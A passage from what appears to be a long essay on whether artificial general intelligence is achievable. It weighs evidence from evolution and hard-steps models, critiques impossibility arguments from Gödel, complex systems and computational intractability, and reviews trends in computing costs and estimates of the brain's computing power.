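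Clever animals provide the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles. The line that led to crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to non-human apes in intelligence.

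All these animals would be unlikely to have evolved such abilities if getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's took extraordinary luck. But they all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and nervous systems evolved only once, so that first step could have been a fluke. The ancestor's nervous system may also have had some hidden feature that made it unusually easy to extend. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins that the animals' common ancestor already had.

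The other gap is between crows and humans. Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once, and octopus or crow brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up to it. According to *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), the biologist Ernst Mayr argued in a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan that only humans, out of roughly 50 billion species in Earth's history, evolved this sort of intelligence. Sagan replied that many separate routes, each very unlikely, can add up to a high probability.

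Mayr's count is weaker evidence than it seems that human intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. Humans are the dominant tool users almost everywhere, and the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, are extinct. Even if the last steps to human intelligence were easy, a young civilisation would probably find itself alone on its planet.

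### The hard-steps model

The timing of human evolution is the other piece of evidence that observers could have found to be different. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared fairly late in Earth's habitable life. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make it too hot for complex life. Carter found this odd because the time evolution takes to produce intelligence and the lifetime of a star have different causes, so there is no obvious reason for them to be similar.

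Carter considered how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers. If it needed far less time than a planet stays habitable, humans should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it needed about the same time, that would be a coincidence. If it needed far more, most planets would never produce any, and the lucky few that did would usually do so near the end of their habitable period. Carter thought this last possibility fitted best and concluded that intelligent life is very rare.

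His model divides evolution into steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. In any one year its chance is tiny, so its chance over a longer period grows roughly in proportion to the length of that period. The chance of completing n hard steps in order within a time t therefore grows as t^n. Among planets that complete them all within the habitable time L, this is the share that have finished by time t:

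share finished by t = (t / L)^n

If t is 4.5 billion years and L is 5.6 billion, then with one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With seven, 21% would have, which matches a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom report. With a hundred, the share would be about three in ten billion. If the model is right, human evolution almost certainly did not require a long series of hard steps.

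Estimates of the number of hard steps vary. Carter first thought that Earth would stay habitable for much longer, and so allowed only one or two. He later revised the number to five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Other researchers have preferred four, or found that as many as twelve would still fit the timing.

The dates of evolution's steps don't show how hard each step was. Hanson explains this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take from under a minute to 100 hours each. If people only hear about burglars who succeed, the locks that normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours will all seem to have taken about 15 to 20 minutes. A lock that normally takes a million years would look the same. Likewise, a hard step in evolution might have had a one-in-ten chance of happening in time or a one-in-a-trillion chance,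 and its date wouldn't show which.

The useful result for AGI is Shulman and Bostrom's inference that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the chance that any of the other four also fell in those six million years is about one in 200. However, there could still have been one hard step in that period, and a single step can be arbitrarily improbable.

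### Rare luck or slow oxygen

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical calculation. They used the dates of four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) to estimate how long each would normally take. To correct for the selection effect, they divided the likelihood of the dates by the probability that all four transitions happen before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The corrected likelihood levels off above zero as the assumed waiting times grow, so the dates don't rule out even extremely long waiting times. They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

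Much of that conclusion comes from the priors. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumed they did not know even the order of magnitude of each waiting time, so they gave equal weight to every tenfold range. Suppose, for simplicity, that the fossil dates rule out waiting times below 100 million years and fit all longer ones equally well. If the prior runs up to 10^20 years, ten of the twelve remaining tenfold ranges lie beyond ten billion years, so there is an 83% chance that the step normally takes longer than that. If the prior stops at ten billion years, the same dates give a chance of zero, because the prior already excludes longer times.

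One argument for very long waiting times uses the example of a protein. A chain of 300 units could fold into more than 10^285 shapes, and a random search for the right one would take many times the age of the universe. Real proteins mostly fold within seconds because evolution has selected chains that fold easily. There was no such selection before life began, so the example makes it believable that the origin of life was improbable. It is less persuasive for intelligence, which appeared after billions of years of natural selection. The comparison works for intelligence only if language needed a particular combination of mutations that were useless separately. Some linguists think that language arose suddenly, but others think it evolved gradually, as the eye did.

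Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also list what could overturn their result, including evidence that a transition happened more than once, or an explanation of the long delays that doesn't depend on chance. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) try to supply both in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

Each supposed hard step seems to have happened only once. This could be because the steps were improbable, or because the evidence of other occurrences was lost. The ancestors of the amoeba *Paulinella* apparently began turning a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part some 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that complex cells had done this only once, when they acquired the ancestor of every chloroplast. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years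 ago, nobody would have noticed. The first success can also block later ones, either by taking all the available resources or by changing the planet. Life may have prevented itself from starting again when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues then attribute the delay to the slow rise of that oxygen. People need at least 53% to 59% of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for the first 91% of Earth's history, however fast evolution worked. This is a plausible reason for a long delay, which Carter had written was hard to think of.

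It weakens Carter's case considerably, because his reasoning assumes there was no such delay. It doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They also accept that if the rise of oxygen was itself improbable, intelligence still depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. Telescopes may eventually help settle the matter, because oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets if Mills and colleagues are right, and rare if the rise of oxygen required hard steps.

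Their oxygen dates can also be put into Carter's formula. If the right conditions began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, humans arrived after 29% of the available time. That would be unremarkable if one hard step had to wait for the oxygen. With two such steps, only 8% of successful planets would be this early, and with three, about 2%. So even if the earlier history of life included many unlikely steps, the part after the oxygen probably did not.

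The rarity of intelligent life in the universe is limited evidence about whether AGI is achievable, because engineers do not have to create life, complex cells or sex, and they already have computers. If evolution needed luck only in those early steps, planets with people could be extraordinarily rare and AGI still be within reach. A lucky step in the evolution of brains would matter more, but engineers might still get past it, because they can make several changes at once instead of waiting for the right mutations to coincide. The evidence from octopuses and crows, together with the limit on recent hard steps, makes a long series of such lucky steps unlikely. This is moderate evidence that AGI is achievable, though much weaker than the original argument made it seem.

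### The cost of rerunning evolution

A more literal argument from evolution is that if a computer could run a genetic algorithm on the scale of natural selection, it might produce intelligence without anyone understanding how. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes varied copies of candidate solutions, keeps the best and repeats the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take, counting only the evolution of nervous systems over the last billion years.

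Most of the world's animals with brains are insects, some 10^19 of them at any time. Shulman and Bostrom gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. That makes 10^25 neurons. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life:

computing speed needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

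Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and about 1.2 million with a realistic model of its electrical behaviour. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, and models that treat neurons in groups could need a thousandth as much as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom give the resulting range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, sustained for a year. The top of that range matches their inputs, but the inputs seem to put the bottom at 10^34, a thousand times higher than the published figure. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, and a century of growth from 10^16 at that rate would have fallen just short of even 10^31.

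Forecasters have since used such calculations as an upper bound on the compute needed to train AGI, but these figures are a poor guide to how much engineers would need. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Big brains also use a lot of energy and take time to mature, so selection often worked against them. An engineer could avoid these inefficiencies by testing candidates directly on reasoning in a simple artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the compute required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would bring their range down to 10^6 to 10^19 FLOP/s, the lower end of which is far below what a phone can do, but a reduction of 5 would still leave the task beyond any existing computer.

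Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. It also assumes that simulating evolution on one planet would be enough. If intelligence on Earth was a fluke, a faithful rerun would probably fail, and engineers would have to simulate a great many planets before one produced intelligence.

Above all, the estimate applies only to people who intend to copy evolution's method. Developers mostly train today's AI systems by measuring a network's errors and adjusting its connections to reduce them, which is far more direct than waiting for useful mutations. The computation this training requires has little to do with the number of insects in the world.

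## Arguments that AGI is impossible or out of reach

Some critics believe they can show that machines will never match human intelligence. If any of their arguments is sound, it outweighs the encouraging evidence from brains and evolution, because evidence that AGI is likely cannot overturn a proof that it is impossible.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts arguments for doubting language models by the kind of limit they allege, and the same distinctions apply to AI in general. Some critics claim that no program could do what people do. Others accept that such a program could exist, but think it would take far too long to run or couldn't be learned from a realistic amount of data.

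### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, precise enough for a computer to check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

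He did this by coding statements and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about proofs. He then constructed a statement, usually called G, that decodes to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system did contain a proof of G, it could also prove by simple arithmetic that the proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. A consistent system can't prove G both true and false, so it contains no proof of G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

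J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in books of 1989 and 1994. In outline:

- Any computer program that produces mathematical truths is equivalent to a formal system.
- If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, there is a true statement G that it can't prove.
- A human mathematician can see that G is true.
- So the mathematician can do something the program can't, whichever program it is, and the human mind is not a program.

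The argument depends on the third premise, which Gödel's theorem doesn't support. Gödel proved only that if the system is consistent, G is true, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. She may reasonably be sure of this for a short list of axioms about arithmetic. But to show that her own mind is not a program, she would have to know that a program reproducing all her mathematical thinking was consistent, and that program could be far too long for her to read.

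People are not known to be consistent reasoners, even when they are very good at logic. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms. In 1902, when the second volume of his work was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction. If Frege could miss an inconsistency in axioms he wrote himself, it is unlikely that anyone could see that a whole mind is consistent.

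Alan Turing had answered the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950, eleven years before Lucas published it. He accepted that for any particular machine there are questions it can't answer correctly, but pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, so finding a question that one machine gets wrong is not much of a triumph, especially as another machine might get it right.

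The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and assert it without contradiction. This shows only that a sentence like this can be written about anyone who makes assertions, not that Lucas is less intelligent than his readers or has a different kind of mind.

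Penrose knew that mathematicians make mistakes, but replied that they can also recognise and correct them. He based his argument on the results they would accept after enough checking, which he took to be sound. Even if those results are sound, the checking could still follow a procedure that a computer could run. Mathematicians couldn't then both recognise the procedure as their own and prove it reliable, which is not very surprising, since nobody can read the workings of their own brain. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, and nobody has ruled out the second possibility.

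The argument also has little to do with the AI systems that people build. A language model doesn't derive its answers from a consistent set of axioms. It makes mistakes and contradicts itself, as people do, so Gödel's theorem puts no limit on which statements it can output. Given the axioms of arithmetic and the corresponding G, it can answer that G is true because the axioms seem consistent, and a mathematician has no better grounds for believing G. AGI doesn't have to be infallible, and Lucas and Penrose show at most that a machine which never makes a mistake in mathematics can't produce every mathematical truth.

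### Brains as systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend an argument that they first made in a book in 2022 and revised in 2025. Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They are strict materialists, so they don't think that intelligence needs anything beyond physics. Their case runs roughly as follows:

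- Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
- Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
- Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
- So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

They call a system complex if it evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, never settles into equilibrium, reacts differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They think faster computers wouldn't help, because the computers would still have no model to run.

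The mathematical core of the argument is the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity, if the average over one very long run equals the average across all possible runs:

average over time in one run = average across all runs

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each.

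Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, but the growth that a single player experiences in the long run is the geometric mean of the two factors, which is a loss of about 5%:

average growth factor = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

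typical growth factor = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a very few of them have won enough to pull up the average. The average is therefore a very poor guide to what will happen to any particular player.

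Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning has a similar problem. Developers train a system by reducing its errors on past examples. Statistical theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, meaning that every kind of case keeps the same probability. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that past data did not represent, so low training error does not guarantee good results in the future.

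The gamble is non-ergodic, but two lines of arithmetic describe it completely, so a process can be non-ergodic and still easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. Their argument therefore depends on some other feature that makes complex systems impossible to model, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't identify that feature.

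A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. In the gamble, the odds are the same in every round, so a program that learned them from the first thousand rounds would know them for all later ones. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a program is sure to fail. A doctor's training often helps when she meets a new disease, even though nothing guarantees that it will.

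### Their objections to simulating a brain

An obvious reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a computer could simulate the brain. They have three objections.

Critics correctly say that the principle is only a conjecture. They also say that modern physics gives it little support, because physical models are incomplete and mostly fit artificial or idealised conditions. So nobody can use the principle to prove that AGI is possible. But it could still be true, and people who claim that AGI is impossible need it to fail for brains in particular.

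They also object that a simulation needs the brain's equations and its exact starting state. That means describing roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information, and nobody could measure all this. The objection is convincing against copying a particular person atom by atom, but much weaker against AGI, which doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

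Their last objection is that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain, and would not predict an open environment. This seems to be a higher standard than anyone applies to people, who can't predict their environment in general either and respond to it as it changes. A perfect simulation that received the same sights and sounds as the original brain would respond in the same way, so it would cope equally well.

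Landgrebe and Smith also discuss a theorem from around 1990 that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as anyone likes. They agree that this removes one possible barrier, since a large enough network could represent the right function. But they point out that the theorem doesn't show that training would find that function, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to find. These are fair limits on what the theorem proves, though they leave open whether training can find a function that is good enough, which people can only discover by trying.

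### From "cannot be modelled" to "cannot be matched"

Even if nobody can model the brain exactly, a machine might still match its abilities. The argument works only if a machine must reproduce the process behind an ability to have that ability, and Deep Blue showed that this is false for chess. Landgrebe and Smith would say that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, while human intelligence shows itself in open-ended situations such as conversation. That difference is real, but the difficulty of modelling a brain doesn't establish that machines can't learn open-ended tasks.

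Engineers regularly build things that work in conditions they can't fully model. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, which must include the turbulent air around a wing. Aircraft designers have only partial models of that air, so they test prototypes, leave safety margins and add controls that correct for gusts. People also bred dogs to herd sheep thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Partial models are enough for many purposes, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no partial model could be enough for general intelligence.

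They also concede that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. This seems to undermine their case, because brains don't contain an exact mathematical model of the world, and evolution didn't have one when it produced them. So a physical system can cope with a changing world without such a model, and it is unclear why a machine would need one.

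At least part of their argument can be tested. They predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests that developers can't optimise for, because the machines can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Taken literally, the prediction is already false. Most paragraphs people write are new, and language models can summarise them, translate them and answer questions about them.

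Landgrebe and Smith's own figures also suggest that models can cope with some unfamiliar material. To show how much leaked test questions can inflate scores, they compare two programming tests. Leading models scored above 70% on the older one, which used public code, but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out in 2025. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the newer test used private code that the models could not have seen in training. They acknowledge that its tasks were also longer and harder, which explains some of the gap. A system that couldn't cope with unfamiliar material at all would have scored close to zero on the newer test.

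A more reasonable version of the prediction is that models can handle new combinations of familiar things but will always fail when the *kind* of problem is new. This is harder to test, because almost any problem resembles an earlier one in some way, and critics could respond to any success by saying the problem wasn't new enough. To make the prediction useful, critics would have to specify in advance which problems count as new. Landgrebe and Smith are careful to say that faulty tests weaken the evidence for general intelligence in machines but don't prove that it is impossible.

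The second edition of their book adds that people depend on unconscious practical skills and that no training data for these skills could ever exist. But a robot learning to ride a bicycle can produce its own data by trying, falling over and trying again, much as children do, even though nobody can write down everything they do to stay upright.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), unlike Landgrebe and Smith, accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that engineers still can't produce human thought by machine learning, because the task is intractable.

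A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer doing a billion steps a second some 40 trillion years. Intractable problems can be solved when they are small, but the number of steps soon becomes impractically large as they grow.

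Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She can use any existing or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Her only constraints are that she must finish in a realistic amount of time and that the program must fit into her computer's memory.

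The standard for success is also very low. For each situation, some of the possible responses are ones that a person might give. Dr Ingenia's program only has to choose one of these slightly more often than random guessing would:

chance of a human-like response ≥ (human-like responses ÷ all responses) + a small margin

If ten responses out of a thousand are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to do only a little better than that. Its margin over guessing can shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries. Van Rooij and colleagues make her task this easy so that, if it is still intractable, the real task must be at least as hard.

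The proof works by connecting her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives examples that each consist of a string of zeros and ones and a single-digit answer, also zero or one. She also has a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. She has to say which. The two cases sound easy to tell apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable. (Like nearly all results of this kind, his relies on an assumption about computation that most experts believe but nobody has proved.)

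Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method of learning. She could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Give the examples to the learning method and let it produce a program.
2. Test the program on new examples.
3. Repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that no short program works.

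The learning method should find a program that does better than chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't if no short program works. Checking whether it beats chance would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no quick solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the fast learning method can't exist, and call this result the Ingenia Theorem. In their view, any AI that people build in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it rigorously.

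### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's task, the examples come from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source, provided that a fast program could generate them. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026.

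The proof needs this freedom because Perfect-vs-Chance is hard only if its examples can follow any such pattern. But Dr Ingenia only needed a method that learns human behaviour. Her method might fail on the strange examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and still work well on people. The procedure would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate. Computer scientists have known this, in broad terms, since the 1980s. Good hash functions are an example, because nobody can learn to predict their output. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a lot of structure. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves.

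Guerzhoy shows how serious the gap is by replacing "human behaviour" in the argument with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no machine can learn to recognise the photographs, which a neural network learned to do in 2012. The argument would also apply to telling dark pictures from bright ones, which a few lines of code can do.

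The same gap affects the claim that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on any pattern. So her failure shows nothing about engineers who only have to learn from people.

One could try to repair the proof by showing that human behaviour is itself complicated enough to include unlearnable patterns. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt messages. Guerzhoy accepts that a machine couldn't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has no access to, but he doesn't find this interesting, and no human could do it either. When people follow a published algorithm, a machine could learn it from the published version, and learning is easier if the data include the intermediate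 steps that people write down.

A successful repair would also have to address inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. No method is best for every possible pattern, but a method can be very good for a particular kind. The networks that learned ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images. Nobody knows whether some structure suits human behaviour equally well, but to prove the task intractable, someone would have to show that none does. That would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which doesn't exist.

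Guerzhoy's objection seems to me decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. He does not claim that machines *can* learn human behaviour in a reasonable time, since nobody has proved it, but existing systems give some reason to think they can. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that every existing AI must fail even their very low standard. Yet when a language model continues an email, it chooses words that a person might have written far more often than random selection would. They could answer that the theorem is about how difficulty grows, so systems can succeed on simple cases but will fail on more complex ones. But emails are not simple in the relevant sense, because there are more possible hundred-word emails than atoms in the universe.

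### What the arguments would rule out if they were sound

Anyone making one of these arguments has to explain why humans can already do what machines supposedly can't. The explanation differs from one argument to the next, and it determines how much of the case for AGI would still hold if the argument were correct.

Penrose proposes that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can imitate. Chalmers pointed out in reply that this would leave AGI possible, though harder to achieve. Penrose's proposal would rule out AGI on ordinary computers only if these processes matter for most thinking, not just for seeing the truth of statements like G.

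Landgrebe and Smith describe AGI as mathematically impossible, but their argument is about whether humans can build it. They agree that the brain is an intelligent physical system, so physics evidently allows intelligence. They deny that people could ever obtain the models needed to build AGI. They must therefore accept that human intelligence arose through evolution and growing up, without anyone modelling it. But developers can also produce abilities without modelling them first, by training a network, seeing what it can do and keeping the changes that help. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that this method must always fall short of what evolution produced, and they haven't done so.

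Even if the Ingenia Theorem applied to human behaviour, it also wouldn't show that AGI is impossible, because it assumes that a suitable program exists. It would only rule out achieving AGI by learning from examples of what people do. Someone who copied the structure of a brain would have information that Dr Ingenia lacks, and a system that learned by trial and error wouldn't need to imitate people.

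Human origins pose a problem for any claim that producing intelligence is intractable. Guerzhoy notes that the Earth produced people by a physical process. If producing intelligence is intractable, then either the standard assumption about computation is wrong or evolution succeeded by exponentially unlikely luck. An observation selection effect would make such luck less surprising, but clever octopuses and crows evolved separately, which suggests that evolution didn't need that luck to get most of the way to human intelligence.

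Van Rooij and colleagues could respond that evolution had an easier task than Dr Ingenia, because it didn't have to reproduce a particular species' behaviour from examples, and any intelligent creature would have counted as a success. This is a good answer, but it also applies to engineers building AGI, since AGI has to match people's abilities but not their behaviour.

The same test is useful for other claims of this kind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that general intelligence requires solving the "frame problem", the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a new event affects. In general this is intractable, because any belief might be relevant. But as Guerzhoy points out, nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. People make a quick guess about what matters and are sometimes wrong, and a machine that guessed as well would be good enough.

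Other critics argue only that language models will not lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that human-level intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works, which language models lack. Guerzhoy reads this as a doubt about whether a network could learn such a model from text, since a large enough network could represent one. If LeCun is right, developers will need different data or a different design, which could delay AGI by many years. That is not a reason to think that AGI will never exist, and LeCun himself is trying to design systems that learn such models.

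## Trends in computing and what they buy

Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, and in recent years AI companies have also bought far more of it. If intelligence takes some fixed amount of calculation, these trends should eventually make that amount affordable. Someone would still have to find the right software, and it is much harder to say how much that search would benefit from more computing.

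### The hardware record

Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. They measure a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* (2026) that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It found little improvement until mid-2024, then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar also grew by about 49% a year over that longer period.

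Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the computing power available for the same money grew a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, or 41% a year. This growth continued as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors and then to integrated circuits. Engineers gave detailed reasons in the mid-1970s and again in 1996 for predicting that the trend would end, but they were wrong both times.

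The recent price figures are estimates. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on chip makers' specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach, and it has to estimate what many buyers paid. Purchase prices also leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out.

The computation used to train leading language models has grown by about five times a year since 2020, while training costs have grown by about 3.5 times a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown by only about 1.4 times a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, because no company can multiply its budget by 3.5 every year for decades.

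xAI's model Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3×10^27 FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, or there may be larger runs that haven't been disclosed, since companies seldom publish these figures.

Some figures for training computation are more reliable than others. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* (2025) separates the figures developers reported from those Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI based its estimates on various kinds of evidence, from the hardware and training time to the model's test scores. It used test scores for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an estimate made that way can't serve as evidence that more computing produces better scores.

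The largest AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates can do the work of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 can draw about 946 megawatts for its computers, more than San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in power, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. These estimates come from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five of the power figures is probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

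### How much computing a brain does

Hans Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do some of its work. He took it to detect edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

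retina = 1,000,000 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

brain = 10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, which gave 10^13 instructions per second, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. He also checked the larger figure, 10^14, against chess. Deep Blue's chips did about a thirtieth of that many instructions per second, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody has measured that efficiency, so someone could make a different estimate of the brain's computing power fit by assuming a different efficiency.

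Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and relied mostly on signals between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals reach a synapse every second. A computer might need between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each:

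low estimate = 10^13 signals per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s

high estimate = 10^15 signals per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, given the right program, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of a sufficient amount, and the minimum could be much lower because evolution had to build the brain from cells and could never redesign it from scratch.

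The estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows which details of the brain matter. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his report, Carlsmith notes that one very detailed model of a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Even the retina's computing needs are disputed. The retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, and newer models that predict its output use at least 10,000 times as much computing as he allowed. Scaling up from the retina to the brain then multiplies the estimate by 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, volume or energy.

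Better recordings of living brains would help, but they might not be enough. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed patterns but not how the chip processes information.

### One chip, one cluster and a brain

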